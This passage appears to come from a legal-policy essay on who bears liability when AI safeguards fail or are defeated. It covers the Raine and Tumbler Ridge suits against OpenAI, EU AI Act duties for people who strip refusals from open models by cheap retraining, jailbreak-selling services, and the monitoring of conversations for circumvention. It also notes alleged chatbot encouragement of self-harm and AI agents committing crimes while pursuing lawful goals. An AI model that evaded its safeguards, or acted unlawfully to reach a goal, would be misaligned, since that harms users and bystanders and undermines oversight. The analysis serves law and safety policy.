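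OpenAI cites more than 100 referrals to help. These are evidence that the safeguard often worked and that Adam knew help was available, but they also suggest that the system repeatedly detected the danger. A jury would have to decide whether repeating the same advice was reasonable once it had clearly failed, much as McGee's jury had to consider a monitor that had shut Autopilot off 23 times. The comparison is imperfect because a driver can still get home without Autopilot, while a person in crisis may be left alone if a chatbot ends the conversation.

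California's courts have assigned suits over ChatGPT to one San Francisco judge, as coordinated proceeding No. 5431. The judge can rule on questions the cases share, such as whether ChatGPT counts as a product. The cases remain separate, so each family must still prove what happened to its own relative.

### What can terms of use do?

OpenAI can try to use its terms of use either as a contract in which the user gave up the right to sue or as evidence that the user misused the product. Whether the contract argument works depends heavily on who is suing.

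An adult user may have given up some claims. California courts enforce certain waivers of ordinary negligence, such as those for risky sports. But the state's Civil Code doesn't let a company use a contract to escape responsibility for fraud or wilful injury, and in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007) the California Supreme Court held that waivers of gross negligence are generally unenforceable. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), a car dealer's contract also didn't protect it from strict liability for a defective car. A clause about using ChatGPT at one's own risk would therefore be most useful against an adult who accuses OpenAI only of ordinary negligence.

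California's Family Code usually lets a person who made a contract as a minor cancel it before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. If the person dies in that period, their heirs or personal representative can cancel it instead, so Adam's parents could probably set aside any waiver he accepted. The rule on parental consent doesn't help OpenAI much either, because it shows that the company hadn't authorised some teenagers to use ChatGPT, but not that it was surprised when they did. Using a chatbot for homework, as Adam first did, isn't unusual at 16.

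A bereaved family in California can bring two kinds of claim. A survival claim is one the dead person could have brought, so it faces the same defences. A wrongful death claim belongs to the relatives, who may never have agreed to anything. But in *Madison v. Superior Court* (1988), a California appeals court held that a waiver signed by a 19-year-old who died on a scuba-diving course defeated his parents' wrongful death claim. Adam's age therefore matters to both claims, because an adult's valid waiver could in practice bind the family too.

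Terms of use give a company no defense against a bystander's claim. McGee had to accept a message about Autopilot's limits before he first used its steering function, but Benavides and Angulo had not accepted any terms. The same is true of victims in the cases over the shootings at Florida State University and in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

The terms may be more useful to OpenAI as evidence of misuse. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it, and it should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. OpenAI will find that hard to show, because banning a use suggests that the company foresaw it.

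Comparative fault is a more realistic argument, and it can reduce damages even on a strict liability claim. A jury would have to judge Adam by the care expected of a reasonable person of his age, knowledge and experience, and his state of mind would make a large reduction hard to justify.

A ban in the terms also isn't a warning. Bloom's distinction between instructions and warnings would count against OpenAI, because telling people not to discuss self-harm doesn't tell them or their parents that the safeguards can weaken in a long conversation. But Bloom was applying Florida law, and a California judge doesn't have to follow her ruling.

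### Section 230 and the cause of death

OpenAI also relies on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. If a user posts a defamatory message on a forum, for example, the victim can generally sue the user but not the forum.

ChatGPT writes its own replies, which is a problem for OpenAI because the law doesn't protect a company from claims over information it helped to create or develop, even in part. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT only rearranges what other people wrote in its training data and responds to what the user types. This argument is weak when the chatbot composes new sentences for one particular person. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law wouldn't protect AI-generated content, though his remark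 wasn't a ruling.

The Raines can also argue that they are suing over ChatGPT's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 didn't protect Snapchat from parents' claim that a feature showing users' speed encouraged young people to drive dangerously fast. Their claim was about the feature, not anyone's message. The Raines' complaint about missing age checks is similar, but their complaint about what ChatGPT told Adam is closer to a complaint about content.

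A ruling about another chatbot gives families some support. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed her 14-year-old son's suicide on a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed as far as they concerned the app's design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. The judge decided only whether the case could continue, not whether the chatbot had caused the death.

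Causation may be OpenAI's best defence. American courts have often treated suicide as a superseding cause, reasoning that the person chose it. But since *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), California has recognised an exception where a defendant's negligence causes a mental illness that leads to an uncontrollable impulse. If Adam had been at risk for years, OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT didn't cause his condition and that he might have died anyway. But the same evidence makes it harder to argue that he chose freely and was solely responsible for his death. The Raines will also say that OpenAI made an existing danger worse, and a victim's vulnerability doesn't excuse a defendant who harms them.

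### The states' suits

Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws (Phillips, *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*, 2026). They accuse the company of hurting children and deceiving adults in a reckless pursuit of profit. They also want tougher safeguards (Katz, *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*, 2026). OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to do so (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

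The attorneys general also allege that some of OpenAI's guardrails are easy to circumvent. OpenAI can blame the user for circumventing them in a suit like the Raines', but the same act could count against the company in a suit over deceptive claims. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers while knowing that an ordinary teenager could get past its safeguards, each successful attempt would be further evidence that the claim was misleading.

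OpenAI's other defences also apply less well to these suits. A state hasn't accepted the terms of use, and a case about misleading advertising doesn't generally depend on what caused a particular death. Section 230 is harder to apply to the company's statements about its own product. But the states have to prove that OpenAI's claims were misleading, and a promise to reduce a risk isn't misleading just because some risk remains.

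California's attorney general filed a separate suit in November 2026. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), the suit accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety and developing models that could endanger the public. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, and California has used this theory against makers of lead paint. The theory would let the state argue that OpenAI endangers people who have never used ChatGPT, without having to show that any particular user was blameless.

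## When do legal duties pass to the person who defeats an AI safeguard?

People who defeat an AI safeguard seldom take over the developer's legal duties. Under the EU's AI Act, a company can take them over if it substantially changes a high-risk system or uses an ordinary one for a high-risk purpose, but these rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Someone who removes the refusals from a freely downloadable model will usually take on no duties under the Act. People who defeat safeguards are still responsible for the crimes they commit and the injuries they carelessly cause, and the developer may sue them. Researchers who test safeguards to improve them face some of the same risks.

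### How the AI Act divides the duties

The AI Act is a safety law that public authorities enforce through orders and fines. Injured people have to seek compensation under other laws, such as the Product Liability Directive.

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider under the Act as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under their own name. It defines a deployer as anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The programmer's firm is therefore a deployer, but the programmer normally isn't, and neither is a teenager who uses a chatbot at home.

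The strictest duties concern high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Suppose a company buys such software, and a recruiter must confirm each rejection before it takes effect.

Under Article 9, the software's provider must assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines much as the Machinery Regulation does. An obvious example is a recruiter confirming rejections without reading them. The measures also follow a similar order, with design changes first, then controls and information for deployers. Article 15 also requires the system to withstand outsiders who try to alter its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses.

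The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the company's own duties when it uses the software. It must take appropriate measures to ensure that staff follow the provider's instructions. The people who oversee the system need the right competence, training, authority and support. The company must also monitor how the system works and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If a manager tells recruiters to confirm every rejection without reading it, the company breaches these duties even though nobody has altered the software.

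The recruiters have no such duties under the Act, so the company is responsible for how they use the system. But a company that trained its staff, gave them enough time and checked their work may have done all that the Act requires, even if one recruiter ignored the rules. The provider and the deployer can both be in breach over the same safeguard, the provider for a design that encourages people to defeat it and the deployer for letting them.

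### When a company becomes the provider

The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways another party can become the provider of a high-risk system. The first, putting its own name on the system, has little to do with safeguards. The other two are making a substantial modification to a high-risk system and changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

A change is a substantial modification if the provider's original safety assessment didn't foresee or plan for it, and if it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose that the provider assessed. Three versions of the recruitment case show how this might work:

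- The company's engineers remove the confirmation step from the software. The system no longer allows proper human oversight, so the company probably becomes its provider.
- The recruiters click "confirm" without reading. They have made the safeguard useless but haven't changed the system, so the company remains a deployer.
- The company uses a setting, supplied by the provider, that turns the confirmation step off. The provider presumably planned for this change, so its duties probably stay where they were.

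The second and third versions can be just as harmful to an applicant as the first, but the definition depends on what happened to the system, and many ways of defeating an AI safeguard leave the system unchanged. The Commission's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification in June, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE. Those guidelines may settle some of the doubtful cases.

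A company can become the provider of a high-risk AI system by changing what the system is used for, without any technical work. For example, a company that starts using a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants can take on the provider's duties to test and document the system.

Once a company becomes the new provider, the original one no longer counts as the provider of that system. This resembles the *Robinson* rule in New York, but it covers only duties under the AI Act and doesn't determine who pays for an injury. The original provider must help its successor by supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and ways the system can fail, and giving access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Chatbot developers therefore have a good reason to put such a ban in their terms.

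Transferring the duties is reasonable when the company deliberately made a change that the original provider couldn't control. It is less reasonable when the original design made the system impractical for the company to use with the safeguard in place. In that case, the provider may already have broken its duty to plan for foreseeable misuse, and a later transfer shouldn't excuse that breach, though Article 25 doesn't address this.

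### Which of these rules apply now?

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days before. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

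Even then, they will have little direct effect on the machinist, the programmer, the driver or a case like Adam Raine's. The Act doesn't normally class coding agents and general chatbots as high-risk. Most of it doesn't apply directly to cars or, under the 2026 amendments, to machinery. For machinery, the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements for high-risk AI into the rules under the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

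The programmer's firm already has one relevant duty, because providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Those measures could include explaining what an agent may do once its permission prompts are off. The firm doesn't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy.

A new ban deals with circumvention much more directly. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban by supplying a system for that purpose, or by supplying one without reasonable and adequate safeguards when such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification. A deployer breaks it by using a system to make such material.

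The amendments' preamble says that providers must consider reasonably foreseeable circumvention, and must take reasonable corrective measures when they observe it or somebody reports it. It also says that the ban covers deployers who circumvent a safeguard. So if a company gets past a weak filter to make such images, both the company and the provider are in breach. If the filter was adequate and the company had to alter the system significantly to defeat it, only the company is in breach. This seems fairer than Article 25's division, because the provider's duty depends on how easily people could defeat the safeguard.

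A person who makes such images at home for private use is not a deployer, so this part of the Act doesn't apply. Criminal law may still apply, and the preamble says the ban doesn't prevent prosecution.

### Someone who modifies a general-purpose model

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and coding agents. Their providers must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale threats to public safety. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that don't comply.

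The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies such a model also becomes a provider. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines treat a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, as an indicator of such a difference. A modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

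Modifiers who don't know how much compute was used to train the original model, and can't estimate it, use a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for other general-purpose models. A modifier above the threshold has to document only the modification. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the duties for such models.

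Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations and lets anyone download it for free. Someone then briefly retrains it with 10¹⁹ operations so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. That person does not become a provider, because the threshold is 2 × 10²⁴ operations, 200,000 times as many as they used.

Compute is a sensible measure of how much ability a model may have gained, but a poor one of whether somebody has removed a safeguard. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research showing that people can remove safety training cheaply, and that ordinary retraining can weaken it unintentionally.

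The Commission could try to rely on its broader test, since the compute figure is only indicative and the guidelines are not binding. Removing the refusals from one of the most advanced models might sharply increase its systemic risk without making it more capable. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances" and cites the one-third threshold, so a modifier far below it would have good reason to object. The Commission's argument would probably fail anyway for the model in the example, because the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

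The original developer may not have a relevant duty either. If its model is below the systemic-risk level and has a free and open-source licence, the developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary, but neither keeps the model's refusals in place. The private user who downloads the altered copy isn't a deployer. So unless the model falls under a specific ban, such as the one on sexual images, the Act may not require anyone to keep its safeguards working.

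The gap is smaller for the most advanced models, whose original developers must assess and reduce systemic risk even if the models are open. The Commission justifies its threshold partly by arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how very large modifications will change the risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of many smaller ones, including the removal of refusals. It can't correct copies that people have already downloaded, so it has to address such changes before release.

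Williams and colleagues discuss three ways to close the gap. Lawmakers could put duties directly on modifiers, require original developers to guard against harmful modifications, or rely on voluntary guidance and clearer rules on compensation. They expect duties on original developers to be necessary, because those companies are few and usually have the resources to act. But these duties could also lead developers to restrict useful modifications. Williams and colleagues would therefore add duties for modifiers only where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

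Legal duties could pass to those who deliberately remove safeguards from a dangerous model and publish the result. A rule covering everyone who weakens a model's refusals would be too broad, since it would include a hospital that weakened them by accident while adapting a model to medical language. The narrower rule would deter companies and well-known researchers, though probably not an anonymous person in another country.

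### What can the developer do to a bypasser?

Most developers' terms prohibit users from bypassing safeguards, so a user who does it breaks a contract. The usual penalty is losing the account. Developers have little reason to sue an ordinary user, because they would have to prove a loss and the user could rarely pay much. They have even less power over someone using a downloaded model, because there is no account to close. The Commission's guidelines allow free licences to include proportionate safety restrictions, but many licences have none.

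Computer-misuse law is more serious, but it doesn't clearly apply to some kinds of bypassing. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits access to a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer used his own login to look up a licence plate for money. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose. By the same reasoning, a user who rewords a question in his own ChatGPT account probably breaks the terms of service but not this law. The point isn't settled, because a prosecutor could argue that a filter closes off part of the system.

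Another American law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and selling tools to do so. It clearly covers breaking a film's digital lock. A chatbot's refusal is different because it controls what the model will write, and the user already has permission to use the software.

Microsoft relied on both laws in a lawsuit it filed in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, along with claims of racketeering, trademark infringement and interference with its computers. It accused ten unnamed defendants of stealing its customers' access keys, building software to generate images with OpenAI's models on Microsoft's service, and selling access with the safeguards bypassed. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group used. In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the defendants, who it said lived in Iran,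 Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said people had used the service to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

The stolen keys make Microsoft's case much stronger than a case against a paying customer would be. Someone who uses a stolen key has no permission to be on the system, so the court doesn't need to decide whether defeating a filter is itself unauthorised access. This makes the lawsuit a weak precedent for ordinary jailbreaks, but it shows why developers may prefer to pursue sellers, who can each equip many users.

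### Who answers for the crime or injury?

A person who gets past a chatbot's refusals and uses the letters it writes to commit fraud is guilty of fraud, just as if he had written them himself. His effort to defeat the safeguard can also help a prosecutor prove that he knew what he was doing. A user who carelessly causes an injury may have to pay compensation, whether or not the developer is also liable.

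AI agents make this harder because they can take steps their users didn't choose. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers AI agents that hire people through online job platforms. Suppose a fraudster gets an AI agent to hire a courier, who collects a victim's money without knowing about the fraud. Criminal law has long treated such a courier as an "innocent agent", so the fraudster is guilty and the courier isn't. But if a user gives the AI agent a lawful goal and it commits a crime to achieve it, the user may lack the intent that most crimes require, and the AI agent can't be guilty because it isn't a legal person.

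Krook proposes making users strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of intent, for risks that are common knowledge, and creating offences for those who knowingly bypass an agent's guardrails. An advantage of these offences is that a prosecutor would have to prove only that the user deliberately removed the protection, not that the user foresaw exactly what the agent would do.

But if the offence covered every bypass, it would criminalise many harmless people, such as the curious chatbot users in Grosse and Ebert's survey. A better offence would also require that the user intended serious harm or recklessly risked it. The programmer who turned off his permission prompts would then usually be safe from prosecution, because he used a setting the developer supplied. He might not be safe if he let the agent continue unchecked after learning that it had tried to break into another company's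 server.

### Are safety testers protected?

Good-faith testers do much the same things as malicious users, but to find and report weaknesses. Developers employ some testers and invite others. An outsider who tests without permission may lose an account or receive a legal threat, and has only partial protection.

The AI Act's research exemptions apply mainly to laboratory work. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act doesn't apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research, or to testing before a product goes on the market, unless that testing takes place in real-world conditions. Neither exemption permits an outsider to break the terms of a chatbot already on sale.

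The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models is more useful to outsiders. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing their most advanced models or publishing the results. The promise covers only evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not endangering the public and following the company's policy on reporting weaknesses. Meta declined to sign, so the promise does not bind it.

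In the United States, the Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors since 2022 not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. This policy doesn't stop a company from suing. The ban on circumventing copyright protection also has an exemption for security research. The policy and the exemption both concern security flaws, and it is unclear whether they cover someone who tests a chatbot for racist answers or dangerous advice on self-harm.

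Researchers asked for a separate copyright exemption for testing generative AI, but the Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024. The US Copyright Office had advised that the researchers' problems came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change. That supports the proposal in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) that developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. The second promise matters because a company can end a project by banning the researcher, without going to court.

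Testing for child sexual abuse material is particularly risky because a tester who shows that a filter fails may have created illegal images. The preamble to the EU's new ban allows such tests where national law provides a defence, so a tester's protection depends on the country. The British government proposed in November 2025 to let authorised organisations do this testing under strict conditions. Requiring authorisation is sensible here because otherwise anyone who was caught could claim to be a tester. For less dangerous tests, requiring testers to report their results and avoid harm would exclude fewer independent researchers than requiring authorisation.

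### Who has which duty?

The table sets out the usual position in the EU. The high-risk duties in it apply from December 2027 or August 2028.

| Who defeats the safeguard | That person's or company's duties and risks | Duties that others keep |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer | No deployer duties for personal use. May lose the account, and answers for any crime or careless injury. | The developer keeps its duties for the model and must have adequate safeguards against banned sexual images. |
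| Employee | No deployer duties of their own. May face discipline or dismissal, and answers for any crime. | The employer must support AI literacy and, for high-risk systems, ensure proper use and oversight. The provider must plan for foreseeable misuse. |
| Deploying company | Must follow the instructions and keep human oversight of high-risk systems. Becomes the provider if it substantially modifies one or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. | The original provider keeps its duties unless the company replaces it, and must then usually help the company comply. |
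| Person modifying an open model | Usually no provider duties below a third of the original compute. Must obey the licence and criminal law, and the ban on sexual images if supplying the model commercially. | The original developer must reduce systemic risk if the model is among the most advanced. Otherwise, perhaps nobody has to keep the safeguards working. |

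## Should a system detect circumvention, and whom should it tell?

A system should usually detect when someone defeats one of its safeguards, and in most cases it should alert the user first. A report to an employer or the police may prevent more harm, but it also exposes people who have done nothing dangerous, and most alarms are false when real danger is rare. Detection also changes who is responsible, because a company that has noticed a danger can no longer say it didn't know. That is the issue in 41 lawsuits against OpenAI over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

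### How detection works

On a machine, a plausibility check raises an alarm when a safeguard's signals don't fit the work, as when a guard that has to open for every workpiece seems to stay shut for a whole shift. The check uses signals the controls already receive, so nobody has to watch the operator. But it can't show who defeated the guard or why, and a broken switch may produce the same signals. DGUV also recommends regular spot checks, which show whether a company's measures against defeating safeguards are working.

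Many newer cars have a camera pointed at the driver. Software uses the position of the head and eyes to estimate where the driver is looking, and sounds a warning if that isn't the road. This is a more direct measure of attention than the force on a steering wheel, though a driver can stare at the road and think about something else.

AI companies check conversations and accounts for misuse. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a three-stage process. Automated systems first search for signs that a user is breaking the rules or may harm someone. Trained staff then read the flagged conversations in context, including the user's earlier behaviour. A small number of serious cases are investigated further and rated for risk against set criteria. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, the company may warn the user or close the account, and users can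 appeal.

Unlike the check on the machine, which detects defeated safeguards, OpenAI's process is mostly meant to catch danger. Circumvention and danger overlap less than one might expect. About a quarter of the regular chatbot users in Grosse and Ebert's survey had tried to get past a refusal, often out of curiosity, so an alarm for every attempt would mostly flag curious people. Conversely, someone who describes a planned attack to a chatbot may not have defeated any safeguard.

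### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company scans one million conversations, of which 1 in 10,000 is dangerous. Its detector catches 95% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 95 of the 100 dangerous conversations and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 10,094 flags, or about 1%, are correct.

In general, if *p* is the share of conversations that are dangerous, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, then:

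share of flags that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p*, the share of conversations that are dangerous, is tiny, the share of flags that are correct depends mainly on *f*, the share of harmless conversations wrongly flagged. If a detector caught every dangerous conversation but also flagged 1% of harmless ones, only about 1% of its flags would be correct. Reducing *f* to 0.1% would raise that figure to nearly 9%.

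Defeated machine guards are much more common than dangerous conversations, so a far larger share of the same detector's alarms would be correct in a factory. If 250 of 1,000 machines have a defeated safeguard, the detector would correctly flag about 238 of them and wrongly flag about eight others, so about 97% of its alarms would be correct.

For rare dangers, a company can add more stages of review. Suppose staff read every flagged conversation and pass on 90% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the harmless ones. Investigators then review the conversations they receive, with the same error rates.

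| | Dangerous | Harmless | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the automatic detector | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After staff review | 86 | 200 | 30% |
| After investigation | 77 | 4 | 95% |

The extra stages remove nearly all the false alarms, but the company misses 23 dangerous conversations instead of five. If it called the police after the staff review, about 70% of its reports would concern harmless conversations.

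The table assumes that staff are no more likely to misjudge a harmless conversation that the detector flagged than any other harmless conversation. This is optimistic, because a novelist's draft of a murder could easily mislead both the detector and the staff. If staff wrongly passed on 20% of the harmless conversations flagged, only about 4% of the conversations they passed on would be dangerous. Reading all 10,094 flagged conversations at five minutes each would also take about 840 hours, almost all of it spent on harmless ones.

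### What detection is good for

The most obvious benefit of reporting users is preventing harm. In 2026 a 25-year-old man in Florida wrote to ChatGPT about a breakup, and his messages turned into threats to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in May federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff, according to ifeng's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of a USA Today report. An officer who read them thought they showed repeated rehearsal and planning. Police arrested the man that month, and in August he pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation. Nobody can know whether he would have attacked her, but the report was not a false alarm, because he had also been sending her threatening texts.

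Detection can also show why people defeat a safeguard. When a company finds a defeated guard, DGUV advises it to make the machine safe at once and then ask the people involved for their reasons, without looking for someone to blame. A visiting technician who finds one should record it and inform the operating company and the manufacturer, which may improve the design. If plausibility checks show that operators at 40 factories defeat the same guard during setup, the guard's design is probably the cause.

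A third benefit is a fairer division of blame. If a machinist opened a guard without knowing that a colleague had fitted a substitute actuator two days earlier, a log showing that the guard had apparently stayed shut since then would support her account. But fairness also depends on what the record contains and who can see it. In the Florida case, the police received the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies, so they couldn't tell from the file whether the chatbot had calmed him or encouraged him. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, OpenAI is trying to keep thousands of the attacker's messages from becoming public (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

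### Privacy, silence and surveillance

People tell chatbots things they would never tell a stranger, and in the worked example, staff would read 9,999 harmless conversations to find 95 dangerous ones. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access to user information and binds them to confidentiality, which makes a leak less likely, but the reviewers still read the conversations.

Geist (2026) warns in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that requiring companies to report more users to the police would encourage surveillance and could expose users to investigation for what they wrote in private. Geist adds that the same standard would presumably apply to emails, text messages and stored documents. The comparison is fair when it comes to reading people's words, but an email service doesn't answer its users or help them plan. Geist accepts that companies must monitor and escalate some cases, and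 wants them to publish their standards and the number of reports they make.

Monitoring may also silence people who need help. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) points out that someone with violent thoughts may stop talking about them for fear of a police visit. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says the company may report an imminent threat to others, but does not refer self-harm cases to the police, because these conversations are so private. A clear, narrow rule like this can reassure users only if they know about it and the company doesn't keep widening it.

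Employers could also use data on circumvention for other purposes. They could measure a programmer's productivity by how often the programmer approves an agent's commands, or use footage from a lorry cab to justify dismissing a driver. Workers who expect this will hide problems, and detection will no longer give the company useful evidence about their causes. In Germany, works councils have a legal say over technical devices that monitor employees' behaviour.

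Designers can avoid much of this by recording the state of the safeguard instead of the person. A plausibility check, for example, can run without recording names. Under the EU's vehicle safety regulation, distraction-warning systems must delete their data immediately after processing and may not make it available to anyone else. This protects the driver's privacy, but it also means investigators can't use the data after a crash.

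Detection mostly catches people who aren't trying to hide. Determined users can conceal their intentions or use a downloaded model that nobody monitors, so a lack of alarms doesn't prove that a system is safe. But a detector that catches only careless people, such as the man in Florida who typed out his plan in plain words, can still save someone's life.

### When does knowledge create a duty?

American law generally doesn't require people to protect a stranger from somebody else's crime. A customer who overhears a threat in a bar may have a moral duty to call the police but usually has no legal one. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976.

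In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned him and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later he killed her.

The court held that therapists who know, or by the standards of their profession should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that may mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking some other step. The court based this duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient. Justice Clark, who dissented on this point, feared that patients would stop confiding in therapists and that therapists,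 who can't predict violence reliably, would have many harmless people committed. Critics now raise the same two objections against AI companies.

California later narrowed the rule. By statute, a psychotherapist can be liable only if a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the state's Supreme Court also refused to impose a duty to warn when a young offender had threatened to kill a child in his neighbourhood without saying which one.

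Learning that a safeguard has been defeated can create duties too. Hobart had to consider warning its customers once it learned that they were removing the guards from its meat grinders. German law goes further and requires manufacturers to watch how customers use their products. According to DGUV, this includes noticing defeated safeguards and acting on what they learn. Employers who know that a safeguard has been defeated and do nothing face criminal penalties. After a fatal accident at a glass-grinding machine, a German court sentenced the company's managers to imprisonment and a fine because they had tolerated the removal of the machine's light barrier.

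If only actual knowledge creates a duty, the safest course for a company is not to look. The German duty to watch the market reduces this problem because ignorance is no defence. A court could also ask whether a company had a reasonable system for finding and assessing threats and followed it, which is how Geist proposes judging OpenAI. Under that test, a company that looked carefully and made an honest mistake would be better off than one that never looked.

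### The Florida State University suits

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. A woman suing OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known about the plan and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A survivor filed a separate suit in August 2026 (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

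The argument that OpenAI "could not have known" is strong if the gunman's messages gave no sign of an attack, since even a careful reader would have missed it. It is weaker if the messages did show a plan and nobody at OpenAI read them, because the company has systems that search for such messages. In that case, the court would have to decide whether OpenAI should have known.

OpenAI also relies on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband replied that free speech can't shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

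### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI can't make the same argument about Tumbler Ridge, because it had identified the attacker's account eight months before the attack. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, described what happened in a letter to Canada's AI minister. In June 2025 an automated system detected the account, and staff reviewed it. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning".

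The plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account believed the user posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, McIntyre reports. Company leaders then vetoed the recommendation, according to the complaints described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). OpenAI denies that its chief global affairs officer, whom the plaintiffs blame for the decision, took part in it.

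The user got round the ban by opening a second account. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed two members of her family at home and six people at a school, and then herself. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found the second account only after she was publicly named as the attacker. Closing her first account may have made her harder for the company to watch.

Seven families and victims sued OpenAI in April. By November there were 41 suits in a federal court in California, including one by the government of British Columbia and one by the local school district. OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California, and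 that British Columbia's law might let some families recover little more than funeral costs.

On 18 November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had invoked the duty California places on psychotherapists, arguing that ChatGPT acted as something like a therapist for some users, including the attacker. OpenAI answered that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also argued that conversations with chatbots deserve the same constitutional protection as books and video games.

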